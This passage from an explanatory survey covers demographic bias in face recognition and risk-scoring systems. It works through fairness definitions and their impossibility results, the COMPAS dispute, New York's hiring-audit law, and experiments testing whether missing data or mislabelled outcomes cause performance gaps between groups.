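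That fall of three-quarters in all results is hard to interpret, because raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in the laboratory reduced correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. Either many of the results that the police lost were false, which would favour the higher threshold, or pictures from the street score much lower than good photographs of volunteers, so the higher threshold discards many correct matches, which would count against it. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

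Officials have refused to say which threshold the police use. The Home Office said that at this threshold the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, it did so in 99.0% of searches at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85. The police threshold is therefore probably 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, the false match rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The Home Office described the same result as a greater chance of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

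The government published the test in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only about a week earlier, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called disappointing. The Home Office responded that a trained operator and an investigator check every result, that police had received new guidance, and that it had bought a new algorithm with no significant differences between groups at suitable settings. It plans to use software from Idemia in a new national matching service. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that version 5.5 of Cognitec's software dates from 2020 and that the company had since reached version 5.9.

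The human checks are weaker than the Home Office suggested. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises an inspection from November 2026, which found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and needs further enquiries. Some officers had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match. The government promised an independent watchdog earlier in November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

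### Missing faces and other explanations

None of the auditors saw the training sets. The three companies in *Gender Shades* did not disclose theirs, and NIST and the National Physical Laboratory tested finished software. Nobody outside the companies can calculate a representation ratio for any of these products. A shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training data is therefore an inference from the errors, and other causes could produce similar errors.

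One candidate is the camera. Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings often expose light skin better than dark skin, and a badly exposed face has less detail to work with. Poor images do seem to explain many missed matches. In NIST's mugshots, which police take with equipment set up to photograph all races well, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches. In the hurried border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others. (Grother and colleagues warn that the mugshot result may also reflect how much time had passed between two pictures of the same person, since ageing causes missed matches.)

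Exposure explains the other gaps less well. NIST found large differences in false matches even on its high-quality photographs. If dark skin in a photograph were the main problem, error rates for darker-skinned men should have been high too. But Face++ misclassified only 0.7% of them, and the British software, at a threshold of 0.8, returned false matches for 0.4% of searches for Black men against 9.9% for Black women. The 2019 re-audit is stronger evidence, because the companies reduced their errors on the same portraits, which must therefore have held enough information all along. Buolamwini and Gebru doubted that skin tone alone was responsible, and suggested that it is correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. FHIBE's findings about bald heads and grey beards are consistent with this explanation.

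The threshold determines whether a difference in scores between groups leads to errors, but it doesn't cause the difference. Most organisations set one threshold for everybody. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that instead fix the false match rate and then compare missed matches, because this can amount to giving each group its own threshold, which removes the gap in false matches from the results.

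Test results also depend on which faces are paired, because software confuses people who look alike. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about a hundred times as many false matches as pairing strangers at random. A test that uses random pairs will therefore understate how often any system will produce false matches in a database full of people from one group. But similarity could explain why the British software confused Black women so much more often than White women only if Black women's faces really do differ less from one another, since each group had about 30,000 photographs in the database.

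Several Chinese developers' algorithms had low false match rates for East Asian faces that other developers' software confused. This makes it hard to believe that differences in false match rates generally arise because some groups have more uniform faces, since every developer's software should then make more errors on the same groups. How similar an algorithm rates two faces seems to depend on which faces it was trained to tell apart. This is the best evidence in these audits that training data matters, though it relies on a company's location as a stand-in for its data. A Chinese developer may also have tested its software mostly on East Asian customers and fixed the errors they complained about. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to retrain one algorithm on different mixes of faces, but NIST ran every algorithm as its developer had submitted it.

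## Fairness definitions that cannot all be met

At a threshold of 0.8, the British police software found people from all six groups about equally often but returned far more false matches for Black women, so it met one common definition of fairness and failed another. When two groups have different base rates, no realistic model can satisfy all the main definitions, even if it was trained on perfectly balanced data.

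### Six definitions

In these formulas, P stands for a share and the bar means "among". A model flags a person when it selects them for something, which may be helpful, such as a job interview, or harmful, such as a police visit.

- Demographic parity: P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)
- Equal opportunity: P(flagged | outcome, A) = P(flagged | outcome, B)
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity, plus P(flagged | no outcome, A) = P(flagged | no outcome, B)
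- Predictive parity: P(outcome | flagged, A) = P(outcome | flagged, B)
- Calibration within groups: P(outcome | score s, A) = P(outcome | score s, B) = s, for every score s
- Lowest worst-group error: choose the model with the smallest max(error for A, error for B)

Demographic parity requires selecting the same proportion of each group. Its defenders usually believe that recorded differences between groups come from past unfairness or shouldn't affect the decision. It suits decisions such as who sees a job advertisement, but it suits diagnosis badly. If half of group A and a fifth of group B have a disease, a perfect test flags those same proportions and so violates parity. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, note that the law sometimes requires this kind of parity, but they consider it often neither feasible nor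 desirable for risk assessment.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, on the moral claim that people who have the outcome deserve the same chance of being flagged whatever their group. It suits cancer screening, where a missed tumour is the worst mistake. But it doesn't limit false alarms, so a model could satisfy it while wrongly flagging far more healthy people in group B than in group A. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, on the principle that an innocent person's risk of a false accusation shouldn't depend on their group, so it suits fraud checks and police searches.

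Predictive parity requires precision to be the same in both groups, so that a flag is equally likely to be correct in either. This matters when each flag leads to something costly or painful. If a skin-cancer model sends every flagged patient for a biopsy, and its precision is 80% for group A and 50% for group B, then one in five biopsies in group A is unnecessary, compared with one in two in group B.

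Calibration applies the same idea to scores. In each group, 30% of the people the model gives a 30% risk should have the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without calibration, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Calibration suits a doctor who weighs a patient's risk against the side effects of a treatment. It isn't enough on its own, since a model that gives every patient their group's average risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between patients in the same group.

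Choosing the lowest worst-group error reflects the view, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that an arrangement should be judged by how it treats the people who fare worst. This approach doesn't require equality, so it gives no reason to make results worse for A just to match B. It suits speech recognition or unlocking a phone, where everyone wants the same thing from the model. But if B's outcomes are inherently harder to predict, a developer may sacrifice a lot of accuracy for A to make a tiny improvement for B.

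### Equal groups, unequal results

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. The outcome occurs in 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
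| All flagged | 500 | 320 |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |

Equalized odds and equal opportunity both hold, and the overall error is 20% in each group. But predictive parity fails, because precision is 80% for A and 50% for B. Demographic parity also fails. The impact ratio is 32/50, or 0.64, below the 0.8 that US employment guidelines use as a warning sign.

The group size ratio here is 1, and if A and B each make up half of the population, both representation ratios are also 1. The difference between the groups comes entirely from their base rates, so adding more people from B in the same proportions wouldn't change it. An auditor who saw only the precision or the impact ratio might mistakenly blame missing data.

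Fixing either failure makes the other worse. To raise the impact ratio to 0.8, the model would have to flag 400 people from B, 80 more than now. Only 40 of the 680 people it left unflagged have the outcome, so if the additional 80 were chosen at random, about five of them would have it. Precision for B would fall to about 41%, and its false positive rate would rise to about 29%. If engineers instead improved the model until its precision for B was also 80%, with the true positive rate unchanged, it would flag 160 people correctly and 40 wrongly. The selection rate for B would be 20%, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.4.

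### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains this example. Let b be a group's base rate, v its precision, and TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates. Among N people, the model correctly flags N × b × TPR and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × FPR. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − v)/v:

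(1 − b) × FPR / (b × TPR) = (1 − v) / v

Rearranging gives

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × TPR

For A in the example this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. The first factor, b/(1 − b), is the odds of having the outcome, which depends on the group, not the model. If two groups have different odds but the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ by the same factor as the odds. With base rates of 50% and 20%, that factor is four. The only exceptions are a model that never flags anyone wrongly and one that never flags anyone correctly.

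Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. A method can meet all three only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

A short argument shows why. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so b = b × y + (1 − b) × x, which rearranges to

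x = b/(1 − b) × (1 − y)

If the two groups have different odds, both can satisfy this equation only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If their base rates are equal, a model can meet all three fairness conditions by giving everybody the base rate as their score. Those scores don't distinguish between people at all, but more informative scores may also meet the conditions.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are calculated, so it also applies to a panel of judges estimating risks by hand. It assumes that the true risk is already known for every combination of recorded features. Larger or better-balanced training sets therefore can't remove the conflict unless they include new features that make prediction nearly perfect.

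### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
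| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were rearrested, it had given white defendants a low score more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

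Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, responded by pointing to the last row of the table. Flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend, so a judge could interpret the flag the same way for both. Northpointe argued that ProPublica's error rates were misleading because they partly reflected the difference in base rates. Consistent with Northpointe's account, Chouldechova found that Black and white defendants had similar rates of rearrest at each score from 1 to 10. She also mentions early evidence that the same score did not indicate the same risk for men and women.

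The two sides were using different definitions, and the equation shows that COMPAS could not have satisfied both. If it had kept a precision of 63% and missed 28% of reoffenders in both groups, its false positive rate would have been 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white ones. It could instead have had equal precision and equal false positive rates, but only by catching white reoffenders at about 1.6 times the rate it caught Black reoffenders. Northpointe's reply therefore shows that some imbalance was unavoidable, but not that this particular imbalance was unavoidable or harmless.

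Chouldechova calculated the harm by supposing that a court gives everyone flagged as high-risk a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds six months, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve an average of 2.7 extra months and white ones 1.4. The gap in false positive rates persisted among people charged with misdemeanours who had few earlier offences, so serious criminal records don't explain it.

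Missing data is unlikely to explain these figures. Black defendants outnumber white ones by about three to two in ProPublica's records, so the group with the higher false positive rate is the larger one. More importantly, the records are a test set that ProPublica collected to evaluate a finished tool, so the groups' shares in them are not evidence of their shares in the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS.

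The base rates are questionable because they count arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% is label bias. The true base rates might then be closer together and the conflict between definitions smaller, but nobody can establish this from arrest records alone.

### The four-fifths rule and New York's hiring law

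US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 in their guidelines on hiring tests. The rule divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the result, called the impact ratio, is below 0.8, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. The employer may still defend the test by showing that it measures something the job requires, so a ratio of 0.64 is a reason to examine a hiring model but does not prove discrimination.

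The rule is a loose version of demographic parity, and it works poorly at the extremes. If a test passes 99% of A and 80% of B, the impact ratio is 0.81 and the employer satisfies the rule, although B's members fail 20 times as often. Small numbers cause the opposite problem. An employer who hires five of ten applicants from A and three of ten from B fails the rule with a ratio of 0.6, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The guidelines allow for this by letting statistical evidence override the ratio in either direction.

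New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires audits based on the same number. It covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary, have the audit repeated every year and tell candidates that it uses such a tool.

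The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.64 and keep using the tool. The required figures also don't show whether the selected people were good at the job. An auditor can't calculate a true positive rate or precision from selection rates alone, so readers of the published table can't tell whether a tool overlooks qualified women or chooses accurately among applicants whose qualifications differ. The figures don't cover age or disability. Auditors may also omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still report its size and selection rate. This exemption avoids unstable ratios, but it applies to the groups most likely to have had too few examples in a model's training data.

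Wright and colleagues reported in 2024 that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. An employer with an unfavorable ratio therefore has a reason to conclude that its software falls outside the law.

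In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

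### When face-recognition metrics disagree

Face recognition poses a further problem because a single product may serve dozens of groups, but a certifier wants one number to judge it by. Researchers have proposed many overall fairness metrics. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, does not prescribe one. The standard does call for false match and missed match rates by group.

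Fime, a company that tests payment and identity products, worked with academic partners in 2026 to compare 19 fairness metrics. *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* reports that different metrics can lead to different conclusions, and that the right choice depends on the type of bias the evaluator is looking for. In *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, Sanon (2026) says the research shows that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

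An invented example illustrates how this happens. Two systems each serve four groups, with these false matches per 10,000 comparisons:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Highest ÷ lowest | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.69 |
| System Y | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.29 |

The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is the same for X and Y, because it ignores the groups in between. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, averages the differences between all pairs of groups and divides by twice the average rate. It runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. By this measure Y is much fairer than X, although Y is worse for groups 2 and 3 and better for none. A certifier who relied on the Gini coefficient alone would reward a developer for making the software worse for those two groups.

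How to combine the groups' results is therefore a separate decision. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond base metric* that people often overlook it when they assess combinations of attributes such as race and sex. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) had earlier tested two proposed measures on the error rates of 126 algorithms and, in response to the results, listed properties that a usable measure should have.

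Thresholds are another source of disagreement. A widely used academic test gives each racial group the threshold that maximises its accuracy, then reports how much accuracy varies between groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) calls the results overly optimistic and strongly discourages the practice, for much the same reason that Grother and colleagues criticised similar studies. *DenseFace* (2026) gives an example in which the model whose accuracy varied less still scored pairs of strangers differently from one racial group to another.

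That academic test also has only 3,000 pairs of strangers per group. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, it would yield about three false matches, far too few to compare groups. *DenseFace* uses about 50 million pairs per group, which would yield about 50,000 false matches at the same rate.

Another study with a very similar title, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026), offers weaker evidence. Alsayed divided people into four groups by the first letter of their names and reported a "disagreement index" of about 1.1, where 0 means that the metrics agree completely. But in his group results for one threshold, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the groups in the same order. His formula gives 0.91 for those results, but 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore arise only because accuracy falls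 when errors rise.

### Replies to the impossibility results

The theorems concern exact equality, so one reply is to accept small differences. How small they can be depends on the base rates and the quality of the model. If scores are calibrated and average 0.6 for people with the outcome in both groups, the equation for x gives the average scores for people without the outcome. With Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39%, those averages are 0.42 and 0.26. With base rates of 51% and 49%, they would be 0.42 and 0.38, a gap that many people would tolerate. A better model also narrows the gap. If people with the outcome averaged 0.9, the gap at the Broward base rates would be only 0.04.

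Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can meet all three conditions only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three only when one of those exceptions is close to true. Approximately meeting all three is therefore a reasonable aim for groups with similar base rates, but it is unrealistic for melanoma, where the incidence figures for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people differ by a factor of more than 20.

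Another reply is to choose a definition based on which mistakes do the most harm. In the example with 1,000 people per group, the model missed 100 people in A and 40 in B, and wrongly flagged 100 in A and 160 in B. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, as it might in cancer screening, the total harm is 1,000 units in A and 520 in B. If a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a miss, as it might in policing, the totals are 1,000 and 1,480. The model satisfies equalized odds in both cases, but A suffers more harm in the first and B in the second.

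The same tool can therefore require different definitions in different settings. Chouldechova notes that US federal courts use a risk score called the PCRA to decide who should get support to avoid reoffending. In that setting, a flag may be a benefit, and failing to flag someone may be the more serious mistake. Her calculation of extra penalties applies only where a flag brings punishment. This approach makes the moral choice explicit but doesn't settle who should make it. A police chief and a wrongly suspected person are unlikely to agree on how serious a false match is.

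In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that when the training data is distorted, requiring equal opportunity can lead a model back to the most accurate rule for the real population. A fairness requirement can therefore improve accuracy in such cases, although people often assume it does the opposite.

Consider a hiring model and a population of 2,700 people from A and 900 from B. Half of each group is qualified. The best possible rule accepts half of each group and is right about two-thirds of the people it accepts and two-thirds of those it rejects. Now suppose that two-thirds of B's qualified people never enter the training data, perhaps because they found other jobs. Here is what remains of B:

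| | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Members of B the best rule accepts | 100 (was 300) | 150 |
| Members of B the best rule rejects | 50 (was 150) | 300 |

Unqualified people now outnumber qualified ones in both rows. A model that minimises mistakes on this data will reject everyone in B, because that makes 150 mistakes in B, while the best rule makes 200. In the real population, rejecting everyone in B would be the wrong decision for half of them, compared with a third under the best rule.

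Equal opportunity prevents this. A model that rejects all of B's qualified people would have to reject all of A's too, which would raise its mistakes in A from 900 to 1,350. The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity on the distorted data, because it accepts 100 of B's 150 remaining qualified people, or two-thirds, the same share as in A. That share didn't change because B's qualified people were lost at random. The best rule makes 1,100 mistakes across both groups, compared with 1,500 from rejecting everyone, so training returns to it.

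The general condition for recovery is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

where r is B's share of the population, η is the share of people about whom the best rule is wrong, and β is the share of B's qualified people who remain in the data. It always holds when B is the minority and η is below a third. It can fail when the groups are close in size and outcomes are hard to predict. If r is 0.45, η is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the left side is about −0.04, and the model will reject everyone in both groups.

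Blum and Stangl found that other definitions recover the best rule less often. Demographic parity fails even when the best rule makes no mistakes, because B's distorted data contains too few qualified people for an accurate model to accept equal shares of both groups. Equalized odds works when qualified people are missing from the data, but not when biased managers have recorded qualified people as unqualified. Reweighting the data can repair either distortion alone but can fail when both occur. Equal opportunity can handle both at once, under a longer version of the condition above.

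The proof requires equal base rates in the two groups, which is one of the exceptions to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, so the two results don't conflict. It also assumes unlimited data, a model that can use a different rule for each group, and qualified people who go missing at random. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other populations and types of model, provided that the most accurate rule is fair and is robust in a technical sense. An auditor would need outside evidence that the base rates are equal, because the distorted data will show fewer qualified people in B whether they are missing from the records or never existed.

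Counting group members would not settle that either. In the hiring example, B's share falls from 25% of the population to 18% of the training data, a representation ratio of 0.73. The ratio would be the same if 300 members of B were lost at random, qualified and unqualified alike. But qualified people would then still be the majority among those the best rule accepts, and with enough data a model would learn the right rule without any fairness requirement.

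## Testing whether missing data caused the gap

An auditor who finds that a model performs worse for a small group needs to know whether more data from that group would help. The model may perform worse because it has too few examples from the group, but the group's outcomes may also be harder to predict, or its records may contain more mistakes. The most direct check is to retrain the model on datasets that differ only in how many examples from the group they contain, and see whether the gap changes.

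### The share-variation test

Vethman and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Discard members of the larger group at random until A and B have equal numbers of people with the outcome and equal numbers without it.
2. Split the remaining people into equal parts. Each part takes a turn as the test set while the others supply the training data.
3. From the training parts, draw training sets of one fixed size in which B's share runs from 0% to 100%. Keep the number of people with the outcome the same in all of them.
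4. Train a model on each training set and measure its performance on A and B separately.

They moved the share in steps of 5 percentage points and repeated the procedure 20 times with new random draws. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, a study of COVID-19 screening, used 10-point steps from all women to all men. Rolf and colleagues found that error usually changes fastest when a group is nearly absent, so small steps are most useful near 0% and 100%.

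Holding the size fixed stops the auditor from mistaking the benefit of more data for the benefit of B's data. Base rates should be held fixed too. Suppose 10% of A and 2% of B have a disease. Replacing members of A with members of B would leave fewer cases in the training set, and the model could get worse at recognising the disease in both groups.

Unequal base rates also give the model a misleading clue. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* reports on classifiers trained on medical scans in which the disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or present only in men. A model that can recognise sex from a scan can use it as a shortcut, a clue that is associated with the outcome in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

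These controls require small training sets. The hospital group in the earlier example has 9,400 patients from A and 600 from B. If the auditor keeps a third of B for testing, a training set made up entirely of B can have at most 400 people, and the other training sets can't be larger. If 2% of those 400 people have the disease, the model learns from eight cases. A result at that size may not hold for a model trained on all 10,000 patients, and this problem is worse for smaller groups.

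### Reading the curves

The auditor plots each group's score against B's share of the training set. These invented AUC values show three patterns:

| B's share of the training set | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloped: group A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Sloped: group B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flat and separated: group A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
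| Flat and separated: group B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Flat and overlapping: both groups | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the curves slope, the mix of groups affects performance. In this example, performance for B stops improving once B supplies half of the data, and performance for A doesn't fall until A supplies less than half, so an even split serves both groups.

When the curves are flat and separated, the model does worse for B even if it learns only from B. Changing the mix won't close this gap. The total number of examples may still matter, because the test used only one training set size.

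Flat, overlapping curves show no gap on the chosen measure, but there could still be a gap on another measure, or a flaw in the recorded outcome that affects both the training and test sets.

Because the total is fixed, this test can add members of B only by removing members of A. Someone planning to recruit more patients needs to know what happens when one group grows and the other stays the same. To test this, Vethman and colleagues vary how much of each group's training data they use, for example 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100%, and train a model on every combination. They keep each group's natural base rate, since newly recruited patients would reflect it.

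If B's score improves when training data from either group is added, the auditor can recruit whoever is easiest to reach. If it improves only with more data from B, the auditor should spend the money on recruiting B. If B's score falls when data from A is added, the two groups may need separate models.

### Heart disease and diabetes in the Lifelines cohort

Vethman and colleagues applied both tests to Lifelines, the Dutch cohort described earlier. Their models used roughly 140 facts about each person to predict cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes years ahead. The researchers compared men with women, people under 50 with older people, and people with and without a college-level education.

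For cardiovascular disease, scores changed with the makeup of the training set only when people were grouped by age. With XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, the score for older people rose until they made up half of the training set and then levelled off. The score for younger people stayed steady until older people exceeded about 60%. A training set of that size with 50% to 60% older people would therefore serve both age groups about as well as possible.

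The curves for sex and education were flat and separated, meaning the model performed differently for men and women, and for people with more and less education, whatever the mix of groups in the training data. More balanced data would probably not close those gaps. But participants reported their own cardiovascular disease in a survey, so if one group was less likely to have been diagnosed, the training and test sets would contain the same error. Vethman and colleagues' curves don't show whether a gap comes from that error or from the disease being harder to predict in one group.

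For diabetes, which Vethman and colleagues identified mainly from blood tests, the curves for men and women overlapped. The AUC was about 0.96 for younger people and 0.94 for older people regardless of the mix. The uncertainty bands for the two age groups don't overlap, but they caution that a difference this small may not matter to doctors.

Adding training data for one age group at a time had different effects on different models. When predicting cardiovascular disease, XGBoost improved for each age group almost only when that group's own records were added. Logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features, improved for younger people with more data from either group, but its score for older people fell as younger people's records were added. So whether more data helps a group, and which group's data helps, depends on the model as well as the dataset.

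### Removing a group from seven datasets

Ceccon and colleagues ran a simpler experiment on five tables of records and two collections of medical images. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept the group in the test set. In a separate experiment, they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive outcomes to negative, for example by recording high earners as low earners.

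This table shows the gap in true positive rates, the other group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% removed | All removed | 20% of positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
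| Crime (local crime rates), non-white | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| German (credit), aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images), dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Removing 80% of a group made no statistically significant difference to any of these gaps. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap for women in Adult and in the chest X-rays, and significantly narrowed it for unmarried people. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation in training data.

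Women make up 32% of Adult, the census dataset that Chen and colleagues used. Removing 80% of them would still leave more than 2,000 women, about 9% of the remaining data and enough for a simple model to learn from. The steep change when all women are removed may occur because Adult records a married man as a husband and a married woman as a wife, so a model trained only on men has almost no chance to learn how being a wife relates to income.

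The narrower gap for unmarried people probably has to do with base rates. Only 7% of them earn over $50,000, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained without unmarried people does not learn how rarely they earn that much, so it predicts high incomes for more of them and misses fewer of the real high earners. Leaving them out of training raised their true positive rate from 0.29 to 0.37 with logistic regression and from 0.35 to 0.51 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

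Some harm may also not show up in the true positive rate. In the skin images, the gap in true positive rates hardly changed, but the gap in balanced accuracy, which averages the true positive and true negative rates, went from −0.01 to 0.04 when 80% of the dark-skinned images were removed. The gap in true negative rates must therefore have changed. The model had been about 11 percentage points better at recognising non-tumours on dark skin than on light skin, and that advantage shrank to about 3 points. The effect did not grow steadily as more images were removed, so its size is uncertain.

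Most of the datasets are also standard tables of records, and Ceccon and colleagues used simple models for them. Such models may transfer well from one group to another because a feature such as years of schooling means much the same thing in both. Models for recognizing faces or speech might behave differently. Ceccon and colleagues urge readers not to use the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend that teams with few records from a disadvantaged group set those records aside for testing before using any for training.

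### Wrong labels and proxies

Flipping the labels of 20% of high-earning women in Adult widened the gap as much as removing every woman. In the chest X-rays, flipping the same proportion widened it more than removing every woman did. Flipping all positive labels brought the gaps to 0.55 in Adult and 0.48 in the X-rays.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward finding more harm from wrong labels than from missing women, because every flip changes a woman's high income to a low one. A model trained on those labels will predict fewer high incomes for women, which lowers their true positive rate. Removing women doesn't inherently push the rate either way. The experiment shows that wrong labels can do great damage, but not that they do more damage than missing people in real datasets, where nobody knows what share of the labels is wrong.

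The models were not given group membership, so they could treat women differently only if their sex could be inferred from other features. How the damage spreads therefore depends on how well those features serve as proxies for the group. Ceccon and colleagues measured this by training a second model to guess the group from the remaining features. Its AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult and above 0.99 for sex in the chest X-rays, but only about 0.69 for race in COMPAS and 0.68 in Folktables.

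With strong proxies, a model can apply the wrong labels to the affected group alone. When all of women's positive X-ray labels were flipped, the true positive rate for women fell from 0.44 to 0.03, while the rate for men rose slightly. With weak proxies, the model can't distinguish the groups and becomes less accurate for both. In COMPAS, where the positive outcome was not reoffending, one type of model predicted that everyone would reoffend, so both true positive rates were zero and there was no gap between them. An auditor should look at each group's rate as well as the gap.

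Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two problems. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of the positive labels flipped, leaving the group out entirely gave a smaller average gap than including it. They warn that hastily adding a group with poor labels can do its members more harm than good. The evidence is weak because the change was smaller than its standard deviation in most comparisons. The clearest case was unmarried people in the Adult dataset, where leaving them out narrowed the gap even when the labels were correct.

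To look for label bias without a clean test set, they propose a measure called separation difference. It is the average of two comparisons:

- the AUC within group A minus the AUC within group B
- the chance that the model ranks a positive member of A above a negative member of B, minus the chance that it ranks a positive member of B above a negative member of A

When Ceccon and colleagues flipped more labels, this measure rose in nearly every dataset, though barely in COMPAS. But it would also rise if B's outcomes were harder to predict. They set no threshold for when a value should cause concern. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ, so someone who knows how the labels were made has to help decide which it is.

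### Two chest X-ray studies that seem to disagree

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect 14 chest diseases. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. The researchers kept the total number of images constant, as well as the number of cases of each disease from men and women. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits, and confirmed the pattern with two other types of neural network and a second dataset, CheXpert.

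When a sex supplied only 25% of the images, its average score was significantly lower than under an even split. Raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant further gain. These results are the sloped curves of the first pattern in the table, and they support the view that having too few women in the training data causes worse diagnoses for women.

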